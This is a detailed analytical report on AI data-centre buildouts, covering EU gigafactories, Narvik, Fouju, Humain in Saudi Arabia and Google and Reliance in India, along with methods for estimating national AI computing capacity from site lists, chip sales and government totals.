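Some companies have announced plans to bid, including the Czech telecoms company České Radiokomunikace. Nokia, Verda, Nscale, Skeleton and the telecoms operator Telia have teamed up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic project, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. Such announcements show more commitment than the 77 proposals of 2025, but none is a contract.

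EuroHPC JU had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, with construction starting that year and operation within 18 months of selection. On that schedule, the first sites would open around the third quarter of 2028. Lot 1's deadline has since moved 12 weeks later, so its sites would open around the end of 2028 if the rest of the schedule shifts by the same amount. In December 2026, EuroHPC JU had not selected any consortium, and no site was under construction.

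Weak demand could still reduce the number of sites. Public bodies lower the risk for investors by promising to buy computing time, but €2 billion covers only a small part of the cost, and the consortia must find paying customers for the rest. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Long-term contracts with AI developers, like those DayOne's customers have signed for capacity in Johor, would be better evidence of demand than public promises.

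A 2024 report by the European Court of Auditors found that earlier EU AI programs had outdated and vague investment targets and were poorly coordinated and monitored, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. The report came out before the gigafactory plan. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a call for proposals in April to improve coordination among the AI factories. The gigafactory tender also has a more precise target than the earlier programs, at least for the number of accelerators.

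### European sites, American chips

The Commission presents gigafactories as a way to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, but the chips will probably be American. Stan's two main objections to the program in July were this reliance on American chips and the small amount of money committed. The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, supported the gigafactories in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) but pressed for sovereignty in the choice of winners.

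*EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, a text reposted by the Spanish documentation center CDE Almería, contains the Commission's reply. Consortia may buy hardware from suppliers in Europe or "likeminded countries", and they may reserve part of their purchases for European startups. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure access to their chips. The letters may reduce the risk of a shortage, but they don't reduce Europe's dependence on American suppliers.

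JUPITER is a precedent for this division of labor. ParTec describes it as a supercomputer "primarily fueled by European research and development work". European companies built it and designed the Cluster's processors, but Nvidia supplied the GPUs that account for nearly all of its AI computing capacity.

A site on EU territory can have an operator from outside the EU and customers from anywhere, unless the contracts restrict them. For example, one of the five Nordic-Baltic bidders is Nscale, the British company that gave ByteDance access to chips in Norway. EuroHPC JU can set such restrictions for the computing time it buys, but that may be a small share of each site's capacity.

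## Commercial sites in Norway and France

Unlike EuroHPC JU, private developers don't have to publish their contracts, but they still need land, permits and a grid connection. There is plenty of paperwork on these for Fouju, a village near Paris, but little for Narvik in northern Norway. Neither site had a finished data center in late 2026.

### Narvik's 230 MW and 100,000 GPUs

In July 2025, OpenAI, the British AI cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway, a data center to be built at Kvandal, just outside Narvik. Nscale said it planned 230 MW of capacity, hoped to add another 290 MW, and aimed to have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs there by the end of 2026. Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive Stargate datacentre in Norway* calls the site a "gigafactory", but it is not part of the EU's gigafactory program.

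At the 2.09 kW of IT power per GPU used earlier, the target would need

100,000 × 2.09 kW = 209 MW.

If the 230 MW is IT power, the site can hold about 110,000 GPUs. If it is facility power, the GPUs fit only if the peak PUE is 1.1 or less. At Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4, the site would hold about 79,000. Either way, Nscale would have needed nearly the whole site by the end of 2026.

Construction is well behind that. In November 2025, workers were still crushing and clearing rock, according to Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025). *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026) includes a photo of excavators on the site the following June. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reported on September 2 that the contractor HENT had contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW, that work had started, and that HENT planned to finish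 in 2027. Only 75 MW of this was new, because HENT already had the contract for one 25 MW building.

If the 100 MW is IT power, the three buildings could hold about 48,000 GPUs, less than half the target. Together they would have about as much power as one of the eight buildings at Abilene.

Reports disagree about the cost of the initial 20 MW phase. Global Construction Review reports that Nscale and Aker are committing about $500 million each, while *OpenAI Launches Stargate In Europe With Norwegian Deal*, a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, gives about $1 billion each. At Epoch AI's flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 MW would cost $760 million, which is much closer to a total of $1 billion than to $2 billion. Bloomberg may have mistaken the total for each partner's share.

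The capacity of the grid connection is harder to determine. Water Power Magazine says that the partners chose Kvandal for its hydropower, low local demand and limited capacity to export electricity to other regions. These are good reasons to expect cheap power, but they don't show how many megawatts the grid operator has reserved for the site.

Nscale has also applied to Statnett, Norway's grid operator, for 1 GW of grid capacity at Hemnes, farther south, and 140 MW at another site. The queue for capacity is so full that the Hemnes project depends on other applicants dropping out, according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026). With Narvik's 230 MW, these plans total 1,370 MW, and HENT's building contracts cover 7% of that.

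### Owners and customers at Narvik

Nscale and Aker originally planned to own the site in equal shares. By mid-2026, Valle and Viseth were describing Nscale itself as dominated by Kjell Inge Røkke, Aker's main owner, and Fenstad called it "Aker-owned". Aker therefore now seems to hold its interest at least partly through Nscale, but these descriptions don't establish exact shareholdings. Nscale has also formed a joint venture with the regional energy group Nordkraft to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

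It is less clear who will use the chips. OpenAI was to be the first customer, taking part of the capacity with an option to expand. By November 2025, Microsoft was presenting Narvik as its own investment, according to Klassekampen. Fenstad still named OpenAI as a customer in September 2026. Both companies could be customers, but these reports don't give each company's share of the capacity. News stories can also easily repeat a launch partner's name after the contracts have changed.

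*Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reported on November 5 that Microsoft had declined an option to more than double the size of a data center contract with Nscale. The contract may be for a site other than Narvik, since Nscale is expanding in the United States, Europe and Asia. A company filing naming the customer and capacity at Narvik would be much better evidence than any of these reports.

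### Fouju's 1,400 MW

Campus IA is a joint venture of the Abu Dhabi technology fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral, and Nvidia. The partners announced it in May 2025 as Europe's largest AI campus (École polytechnique, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*, 2025). The usual figure for its size is 1.4 GW, but the public documents also contain several smaller figures.

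| Capacity | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | Several campuses across France | Ambition announced in June 2026 |
| 1,400 MW | Grid connection for the finished campus | Design limit, with no contracted date |
| 700 MW | Grid connection before the end of 2029 | Contract signed |
| 240 MW | Grid connection by the end of 2027 | Contract signed |
| Up to 200 MW | Computing capacity for Mistral | Secured in June 2026, according to the local authority |

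The 3 GW figure for Campus AI comes from Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026) and includes a second site that the partners had not yet selected.

The grid figures come from RTE (2026), France's transmission grid operator, which signed the connection contract in January. *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), the official report on the public consultation, described an earlier plan for a provisional 700 MW substation by 2028 for the project's first phase. Under the contract, only about a third of that power will be available when the first phase opens.

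RTE has committed to 700 MW and will design the equipment so that the campus can later grow to 1,400 MW if the grid has the capacity. During the consultation, the internet forum LaFibre.info (2025) asked whether the second 700 MW would need a new power line or a link to other lines nearby, a question the contract announcement does not answer.

### Permitted, financed and under construction

According to the *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026) from the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the state authorized three companies on July 29, 2026, to operate three data centers (DC1, DC2 and DC4), and the building permit for the first phase followed on August 28. Durand and Gillard describe nine more data centers, to be built from 2029. Opponents' unsigned slides, *Projet Campus IA* (2026), give a total of eleven and show construction continuing until 2038. The authorizations to operate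 therefore cover about a quarter of the planned data centers.

Campus IA estimates the total cost at €30–50 billion and the first phase at €8 billion. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* converts €50 billion to $58 billion, which makes €8 billion about $9.3 billion. At Epoch AI's flat rate, that would pay for roughly 244 MW of IT power, a plausible size for three large buildings.

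The breakdown of the €8 billion is less plausible. Durand and Gillard assign €4 billion to the three data centers with their computers, and the other €4 billion to a training and support building and the provisional substation. But Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026) gives just over €120 million for the contract to build the final 1.4 GW substation and shared infrastructure, and the opponents' slides put all shared infrastructure at €300 million. The second €4 billion probably includes part of the data centers' cost by mistake.

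Campus IA pays only for the shared infrastructure, according to the slides. Data center developers are expected to provide €12–15 billion for the buildings, and operators and their customers up to €35 billion for equipment. The construction contract with Eiffage, Clemessy's parent company, is a firmer commitment than these expectations, but it is worth about 0.25% of €50 billion.

There is little evidence that construction has started. The local authority's timeline has work on the first phase starting in September 2026, but a heading in the same document dates that work to 2027–2028. Both could be right if builders prepare the ground first. A deputy told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that construction had "just been launched", but the deputy was attacking the project and may have meant that it had been approved. Archaeologists were also due to keep digging on 15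 hectares until the end of 2026.

The project faced six legal challenges by October 23, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. A legal challenge does not automatically stop work in France, but it could make lenders more cautious. The local authority still expects delivery in early 2028.

### 848 MW for servers

The opponents' slides give the full campus 848 MW of IT power, on a connection of 1,400 MW of which it would use 1,200 MW. The slides are hostile to the project, but their technical figures fit together well. The eleven buildings range from 48 to 96 MW, except that DC1 has 80 MW. Six buildings of 96 MW, four of 48 MW and DC1 would add up to exactly 848 MW. The ratio of power used to IT power is also realistic:

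1,200 / 848 ≈ 1.42,

which is close to Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4.

On these figures, servers would get 61% of the 1.4 GW. The campus would be finished around 2038, with about as much IT power as Abilene had in late November 2026.

For DC1, the slides give a connection of 130 MW and a PUE of 1.24, rising to 1.5 in extreme heat. The building would then need 80 × 1.5 = 120 MW on the hottest days, so the connection leaves a small margin. If the other buildings are similar, the first 240 MW from the grid could support

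240 / 1.5 = 160 MW

of IT power in a heat wave. That is less than the 176 to 272 MW that the three permitted buildings would have in total, and less than Mistral's 200 MW if that is IT power. Mistral may therefore have to wait for more grid power before it can use its full share.

Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre* reports that the campus would use up to 10.5 TWh a year, more than the 7 TWh used by the national rail network. But 10.5 TWh is what the campus would use if it drew 1,200 MW all year. At the 60–80% average load that Epoch AI considers typical, it would use 6.3 to 8.4 TWh, which could be more or less than the railways use.

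The same article gives the 613 backup generators a combined capacity of 4.6 GW, or 7.5 MW each, far more than a data center's diesel generator normally produces. French permits rate combustion equipment by the heat content of the fuel it burns, so the 4.6 GW is probably heat input. At 40% efficiency, the generators would produce about 1.8 GW of electricity, or 3 MW each. Treating the 4.6 GW as electrical output, as one might when adding up generators from an American air permit, would overestimate the power the campus uses almost fourfold.

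The slides also estimate that the campus would need more than a million H100s, apparently by dividing 848 MW by the chip's 700 watts. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 for servers and other IT equipment lowers the estimate to about 700,000. Newer chips would provide more computing for the same power. At the round values used earlier, 848 MW would support around 406,000 recent Nvidia GPUs, equal to about a million H100e.

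### Planning files and satellite images

Fouju's files give the IT power of individual buildings, the dates when grid power should arrive, and the companies that will operate each data center, none of which an image could show before construction. The slides also list about 680 chillers on the roofs, or one for every 1.25 MW of IT power, so an analyst could count the chillers in later images of a finished building and compare the result with the plan.

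The files also help explain activity at the site. Archaeological digs disturb the soil and could easily look like clearing for a data center in free satellite images. A new prison less than 100 meters away is another possible source of confusion. According to the slides, work on it was due to begin in September 2026, the same month as work on the campus. An analyst who relied on images alone might date the start of construction too early or count the wrong building site.

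Images are better evidence of progress. Regular images of Fouju could show whether foundations were laid after the digs, and images of Narvik could show how many of HENT's three buildings have roofs.

Public access to information about these projects is also limited. The official guarantors of the Fouju consultation noted in CNDP's *Avis sur la réponse de Campus IA au bilan des garant.e.s* (2026) that the environmental studies would become public only with the formal inquiry, which opened on April 30, 2026, almost a year after the project was announced. In Narvik, according to Klassekampen, council members invited to an extraordinary meeting about an "industrial investment" had to sign a confidentiality agreement and return all the papers afterward.

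Images may also be less useful at Narvik because Nscale wants to cool the site with seawater, using a pump station and heat exchangers at the boat harbor in Bjerkvik (Seglsten, *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann*, July 2026). If it does, the buildings may have few fans to count, and Epoch AI's cooling model would then underestimate their power. Nscale expects the system to reduce electricity use considerably, so the default peak PUE of 1.4 would probably be too high as well.

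Narvik meets Epoch AI's entry rules for planned sites more clearly than Fouju does. An entry for either site would have to list current capacity as zero, as Epoch AI does for Stargate UAE. Fouju might also need more than one entry, because Campus IA expects to rent or sell space to several cloud and AI companies.

### The EU's data center database

The EU also requires data centers to report their size, which could in principle fill many of these gaps. The rules come from the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and cover data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, except those used only for defense or civil protection. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 specifies what operators must report for a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May for the previous calendar year.

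The list includes installed IT power, floor area, water use, total energy use and the energy used by IT equipment. With these figures for a single site, an analyst could check its capacity and how heavily its operator uses it. The list does not include the number or type of AI chips, so the analyst would still have to guess the site's computing speed.

However, outsiders can't look up individual sites, because the regulation makes each data center's report confidential. The Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, with some breakdowns by type and size. The largest size class starts at 10 MW, so DC1 at Fouju would share a class with a data center that has an eighth of its IT power. The directive separately requires operators to publish some information, including installed power, but exempts trade and business secrets.

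The Commission estimates that only about a third of the data centers that should have reported did so in the first round. If France's total rises by 200 MW in a later year, the cause could be a new campus or several old data centers reporting for the first time.

The 2024 regulation was the first phase of a planned EU rating scheme, and the Commission scheduled the next phase for 2026. A rating would make it easier to compare the efficiency of individual data centers, but it would not by itself show a site's capacity in megawatts. The Fouju site will have no data to report until it opens. EU rules of this kind apply in Norway only if the country adopts them through the European Economic Area.

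## Government announcements in Saudi Arabia and India

The Saudi state's Public Investment Fund and the oil company Saudi Aramco own Humain, a Saudi AI company launched in May 2025. Aramco has held its 49% stake since November 1, 2026. In India, the state of Andhra Pradesh is promoting a large Google project, and the national government subsidizes computing through a program called the IndiaAI Mission. Officials in either country may announce a target, a loan, a land transfer or a list of approved suppliers, and most of these can come long before a data center exists.

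| Project | Promise | Strongest evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | November 2025: first phase of 100 MW, operations from 2026 | August 2026: AMD chips running, 13,000 expected by year-end |
| Humain with Nvidia | May 2025: up to 500 MW over five years | October 2026: phased plan for up to 84 MW |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | February 2025: first phase of 1.5 GW by 2028 | September 2026: construction started on 100 MW |
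| Google in Visakhapatnam | October 2025: AI hub, with $15 billion to be invested by 2030 | September–October 2026: 425 acres registered, excavators clearing land |
| Reliance in Jamnagar | June 2026: 168 MW within two years | June 2026: published agreement with Meta as tenant |
| IndiaAI Mission | August 2026: over 38,000 GPUs "brought on board" | Approved suppliers, and 9.3 million GPU-hours granted |

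### Humain's targets

In November 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company aimed to reach 1.9 GW by 2030. A year later its target for 2030 was 3 GW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain also has a "pipeline" of 6.6 GW by 2034. The Saudi national target for 2030 is 1.5 GW, half of Humain's own target for that year.

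The best figure for operating capacity comes from the communications ministry, which reported 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 440 MW at the end of 2025, according to IT Business Net's newswire release *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026). This covers all Saudi data centers, AI or not. There are more than 60 facilities, averaging under 8 MW each, so few can be large AI sites. If the country kept adding 27 MW a quarter, it would have about 980 MW at the end of 2030, well short of even the national target.

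### Chips from AMD and Nvidia

AMD chips are the strongest evidence that Humain has AI capacity. AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with Humain and the network equipment maker Cisco that would start operating in 2026, with a 100 MW first phase using AMD's MI450 chips. AMD (2026) reported on August 31 that Humain was serving customers from a cluster of MI355X chips, an earlier model. The next phase, of up to 250 MW, is due to begin in 2027, and AMD said the venture was "on track" for its goal of up to 1 GW by 2030.

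The size of the cluster is less certain. Amin expected Humain to deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online*. Those GPUs would need about 27 MW at the 2.09 kW of IT power per GPU that earlier sections used for Nvidia chips. AMD's chips draw somewhat more, but the total would still be around a third of the promised 100 MW. Either the first phase began small and with older chips, or most of it has moved to 2027.

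Humain's plans with Nvidia have become smaller and more specific. In May 2025, the two companies announced up to 500 MW over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. In November 2025, Humain announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, some of them in the United States. The October 2026 plan is for up to 84 MW and about 27,000 GPUs. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of this is for an unnamed US customer.

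EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that about 6,000 B300s, needing 14 MW, were to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026. Another 21,000 GPUs of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, would follow in mid-2027, subject to final agreements. The first phase would need about 2.3 kW per GPU, which is close to the usual value, so the chip and power figures are at least consistent.

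Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier targets. It planned to begin deploying the B300 generation, which includes the GB300, only at the end of 2026. This suggests the 18,000-GPU machine promised in 2025 had not been built by October, unless the start date applies only to the new order.

Humain needs US approval for these chips, as G42 does in the UAE. In November 2025, Humain received the same authorization as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s, which would need roughly 73 to 146 MW. The 600,000 GPUs would need about 1,250 MW. Chips installed in the United States need no export license, but a Saudi buildout near that size would require much larger approvals.

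### Loans for 25 MW of chips and 1 GW of grid

On November 8, 2026, Humain signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra, for up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) in total. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides the total into up to $293 million for GPUs with about 25 MW of IT load and up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could later serve up to 1 GW of IT capacity. Reporting the full sum as funding for 1 GW of computing would overstate the computing by a factor of 40.

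Even the 25 MW may need more money. At Epoch AI's flat rate of $26 million per megawatt, the servers and networking would cost $650 million, more than twice the GPU loan. Humain could pay the rest from the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is contributing in 2026. Neither the lender nor Humain has disclosed how much Humain has drawn from either loan. The amount drawn would be better evidence of a purchase than the maximum Humain can borrow.

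The loans also carry out part of an earlier non-binding framework, which Infra and Humain signed in January 2026 for up to $1.2 billion and 250 MW. Adding the $667 million to the $1.2 billion would count the same money twice. IT Business Net wrongly reports the framework as $12 billion.

The construction contracts are more informative than the announcements. According to Nexithon Technologies, Al Moammar Information Systems' construction contract grew from 50 to 250 MW and is worth more than 8.77 billion riyals. That is about $9.4 million per megawatt, which is plausible for buildings and power equipment, for which Epoch AI assumes $12 million. The contract is strong evidence that Humain intends to build 250 MW, but the price leaves no money for chips.

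### Oxagon's first 100 MW

Oxagon is the industrial part of Neom, a development on the Red Sea coast. In February 2025, Neom and the developer DataVolt agreed to build a 1.5 GW first phase there by 2028 for about $5 billion. That is too little for the planned capacity, since it comes to $3.3 million per megawatt, about a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for the cost of the buildings alone.

On September 1, 2026, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* reported that construction had begun on 100 MW of a 360 MW phase, with the 100 MW due in 2028. In February 2025, 1.5 GW was due by then, so the capacity due has fallen by 93%. The 1.5 GW is now the planned size of the whole campus.

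In October, Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* described a preliminary agreement for the AI cloud company Nebius to take up to 50 MW of the same 100 MW. The agreement is evidence of demand but adds no capacity. Free satellite images should be enough to show whether land clearing matches the reported start, even though wartime limits make sharp images of the Gulf harder to buy.

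### Google's hub in Visakhapatnam

Google announced its AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh, in October 2025. It plans to invest $15 billion in India between 2026 and 2030. *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh, 2026) summarizes, in Japanese, a Business Standard interview with the Google infrastructure executive Alexander Smith. Smith said that the company had broken ground on the 1 GW hub in April 2026. He expected builders to finish the first phase in 24 to 30 months, operation to start soon afterward, and all phases to be running within five years.

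Counting from the interview in late August 2026, Google's range would put completion between August 2028 and February 2029. The state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, has given August 15, 2028, as the opening date (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). That date is India's Independence Day and falls at the start of Google's range. The inauguration could be for only one building, so the hub may not have its full 1 GW of capacity by then.

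Land is the best-documented part of the project. In September 2026, the Telugu-language newspaper Andhra Jyothy reported that 425 acres (172 hectares) had been registered in the names of two companies. Registration is a legal step beyond a promise, and researchers can search for the companies' names in permits and company filings.

*Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026), an AFP story carried by The New Indian Express, reported in October that excavators were clearing forest and farmland for the project. This is the strongest evidence of construction because it comes from neither Google nor the state. It supports the claim that work has started, but not any figure in megawatts.

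Supplying the power is a much larger task than providing the land. Smith said a complete AI hub needs renewable generation and transmission lines, as well as cables and the data center itself. A signed grid contract with dates, like the one for Fouju, would show how much of the gigawatt could run in 2028.

Google's $15 billion is not proof of 1 GW of computing. At Epoch AI's flat rate, that sum would cover the buildings and only a small part of the chips for 1 GW, or everything for about 390 MW. Google designs its own chips and may pay less than this rate, but some of the money will go to undersea cables.

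Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* that the hub will be spread across three campus locations. Any later satellite estimate of the project will need to cover all three, which Epoch AI might list as separate sites if they are far enough apart.

### Reliance's 168 MW and 120 MW

The Indian conglomerate Reliance's project at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, is smaller than Google's and has a named customer, Meta. In a joint statement in June 2026, the two companies announced that Reliance would deliver a 168 MW data center within two years and lease capacity in it to Meta. According to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), renewable energy would power the site and desalinated seawater would cool it. Meta is separately backing nearly 1 GW of renewable energy in India, which does not count toward the data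 center's 168 MW.

An agreement with Meta as a tenant is better evidence than the developer's own target, because Meta's plans depend on delivery. But the agreement can't show what had been built at Jamnagar by December, and the site isn't due until mid-2028.

At its shareholder meeting later that month, Reliance promised a 120 MW AI computing facility by the end of 2026, according to Yadav (2026), in *Reliance AGM 2026*. The two figures could easily describe one building, since 168 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 gives

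168 / 1.4 = 120 MW

of IT power. The dates count against this, because the facility for Meta is due about 18 months later. Until Reliance clarifies the relationship, adding the figures to get 288 MW would be unsafe. The 120 MW deadline is also the easier one to test, as a facility of that size should have visible cooling equipment by the time it opens.

### The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about 104 billion rupees over five years. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) reports that the program has brought more than 38,000 GPUs "on board" and offers them to startups and researchers at about 65 rupees an hour. That total covers the whole program, and the GPUs are not all in one data center.

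India's government invites companies to bid, approves the suppliers and subsidizes the hourly price, but it does not run the GPUs itself. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports 14 winning companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. In the first round, the government approved ten of them "to procure and supply" 18,693 GPUs. A company approved to procure GPUs may not have bought them yet, so the 18,693 figure covers GPUs offered as well as any already installed.

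Officials' remarks do not settle how many of the GPUs are running. One official told Business Standard that uptake in India was too low and that companies should be able to sell the computing abroad, which suggests that suppliers had idle chips. But weak demand also gives suppliers a reason to delay buying the remaining GPUs. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of GPU time, which should make installation more likely.

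Usage figures are modest. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported in August that the government had granted 9.318 million GPU-hours to 237 projects. If all 38,000 GPUs were available, that would occupy them for

9,318,000 / 38,000 ≈ 245 hours,

or about ten days. The total may exclude computing for the 20 Indian foundation models that the government also supports, so actual use could be much higher. Still, granted hours are a better guide to use than the number of chips on suppliers' lists.

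The count also includes both fast and slow chips. Over three quarters of the first-round GPUs were Nvidia H100s or H200s, which have the same 8-bit speed, but the program also has much cheaper Intel chips. If all 38,000 were H100s, they would need about 46 MW of IT power and have less than 4% of Abilene's computing speed. As with the million accelerators planned at Ulanqab, the number installed could be far lower.

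ANI also mentions an order for a "1.1 EFLOPS" AI system. That would equal about 560 H100s if the figure is for 8-bit precision, but would put the system in the same class as JUPITER if it is for 64-bit precision.

### One project, several announcements

Humain's partnerships are easy to double-count. Besides the 500 MW with Nvidia and up to 1 GW with AMD, the company signed a framework with xAI for 500 MW and agreed on a joint venture with center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecoms company stc, for up to 1 GW. These figures add up to 3 GW, which is also Humain's target for 2030, but the plans probably overlap, which would make the sum too high. Nvidia and AMD supply chips, center3 builds and runs data centers, and xAI would use them, so three of the four announcements could include the same megawatt.

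The figure of 250 MW also recurs in the January financing framework, the Al Moammar construction contract and AMD's next phase. These could be three separate projects, or one project described by its lender, builder and chip supplier. Only a list of buildings, with the contractor and chips for each, would show which is the case.

In India, the overlap is mainly between company and government totals. Naidu said in November that Andhra Pradesh had attracted investment proposals worth 32.49 trillion rupees, roughly $350 billion, since June 2024. That total presumably includes Google's project, which falls within the period, so adding its $15 billion would probably count it twice. On December 1, Google and the state government jointly announced further plans for hardware assembly, logistics, education and healthcare around the hub (The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital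 infrastructure* (2026)). These plans may bring new investment, but they do not include a second data center. Jio Platforms belongs to the Reliance group, so its GPUs could appear both in the IndiaAI Mission's count and in Reliance's 120 MW.

### Using an announcement as a lead

Most research on a new site still begins with an announcement. Google's gave a city, a sum and an opening year about two years before there could be any chillers to count. Reporters could then look for land records and excavators. Smith also said the hub would use air cooling, so analysts know which equipment to expect on the finished buildings.

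A series of dated announcements can also show how a plan has changed. The reduction at Oxagon is visible only because Neom and DataVolt published a capacity and a year in February 2025. If a developer promises "gigawatts" without a date, no one can judge whether the project is late.

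## From single sites to national totals

Researchers estimate a country's AI computing capacity in three main ways. They add up the capacity of known sites, divide the world's chip sales among owners, or use the government's total. The table gives recent results for four regions, with percentages of world AI computing.

| | Known sites | Chip supply | Government total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% (May 2025) | 72% (since 2022) | None in comparable units |
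| China | 15% (May 2025) | About 10% (since 2022) | 2,185 exaflop/s at 16 bits (June 2026) |
| Europe | About 5% (2026) | Part of the remaining 18% | Incomplete power and energy totals |
| Gulf | Stargate UAE still at zero | Part of the remaining 18% | 467 MW for all Saudi data centers (early 2026) |
| Coverage | 10–20% of the world for the 2025 shares | Five chip designers, plus customs records | Unknown |

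### Adding up known sites

Pilz and colleagues used this method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 paper behind Epoch AI's older list of computing clusters. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance on that list and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had very small shares.

These percentages describe the list, which covered an estimated 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025. In a note to *GPU Clusters*, the list's current version, Epoch AI still considers the distribution "broadly representative". That holds only if researchers were about as likely to find a Chinese cluster as an American one. If they had found 20% of American capacity but only 10% of Chinese capacity, China would have had 40% as much computing capacity as the United States, instead of the 20% that the list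 implies.

Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data through July 2025 but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

The 2025 shares are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's data center dataset, which covers 46% of the world's AI computing, has replaced the list as the source for individual sites. Epoch AI now relies on chip sales and customs records for country shares.

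The newer dataset would also be a poor basis for country shares. Huawei's campus at Horinger and VNET's at Ulanqab, both in China, together have 391 MW of IT power, or 2.5% of the 15.7 GW in the dataset in late November 2026. Counting only those two sites, China would rank below Malaysia, where DayOne's Nusajaya campus has 473 MW. Adding a Wuhu site the size of Horinger would bring China's share to about 4%.

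### Why Chinese sites go missing

Secrecy is one reason China's computing capacity is hard to measure. Chinese companies that use smuggled chips have a motive not to publicize them. Chinese laboratories also stopped entering their fastest machines in the TOP500 ranking in the early 2020s, so the ranking understated China's share until LineShine entered it in June 2026.

The language researchers search in matters because most leads come from news stories, social media and company announcements. The notice that helped date Building 2 at Horinger came from a local Chinese government, and a researcher who searched only in English would probably have missed it.

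Many Chinese sites are also small. China's National Data Administration counted 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply 1.57 kW per chip. At that rate, 10,000 of Huawei's 910C chips need about 16 MW, far below the dataset's usual threshold of 100 MW. Epoch AI acknowledges in its methodology that sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

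If each of the 42 clusters had exactly 10,000 910Cs, together they would have about 319,000 H100e, a fifth of China's official total at the time. The rest must be in larger clusters or smaller centers.

Epoch AI's lower threshold outside the United States has the opposite effect, making other countries' shares too high. For China, the missing sites clearly outweigh this effect. Chinese companies own about 11.5% of world AI computing when measured by power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an analysis published with a scenario about Europe's future in AI. That is around three times the share implied by the known sites.

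### Dividing chip sales among owners

A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, so counting chips is easier than finding every building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates chip deliveries for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from financial reports and analysts' figures, then converts them into H100 equivalents (H100e). The total had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

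Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split this revenue among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. It checks the result against the companies' capital spending, which led it to raise Meta's recent share. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says Epoch AI also draws on its own analysis of large data centers.

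Epoch AI calculates that the five companies owned 71% of the computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share owned by American companies must be higher, since the five do not include SpaceXAI.

Epoch AI groups all companies based in China into a single category. This category contains Huawei's chips and most of the models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules, such as the H20. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and does not cover where the owners install their hardware.

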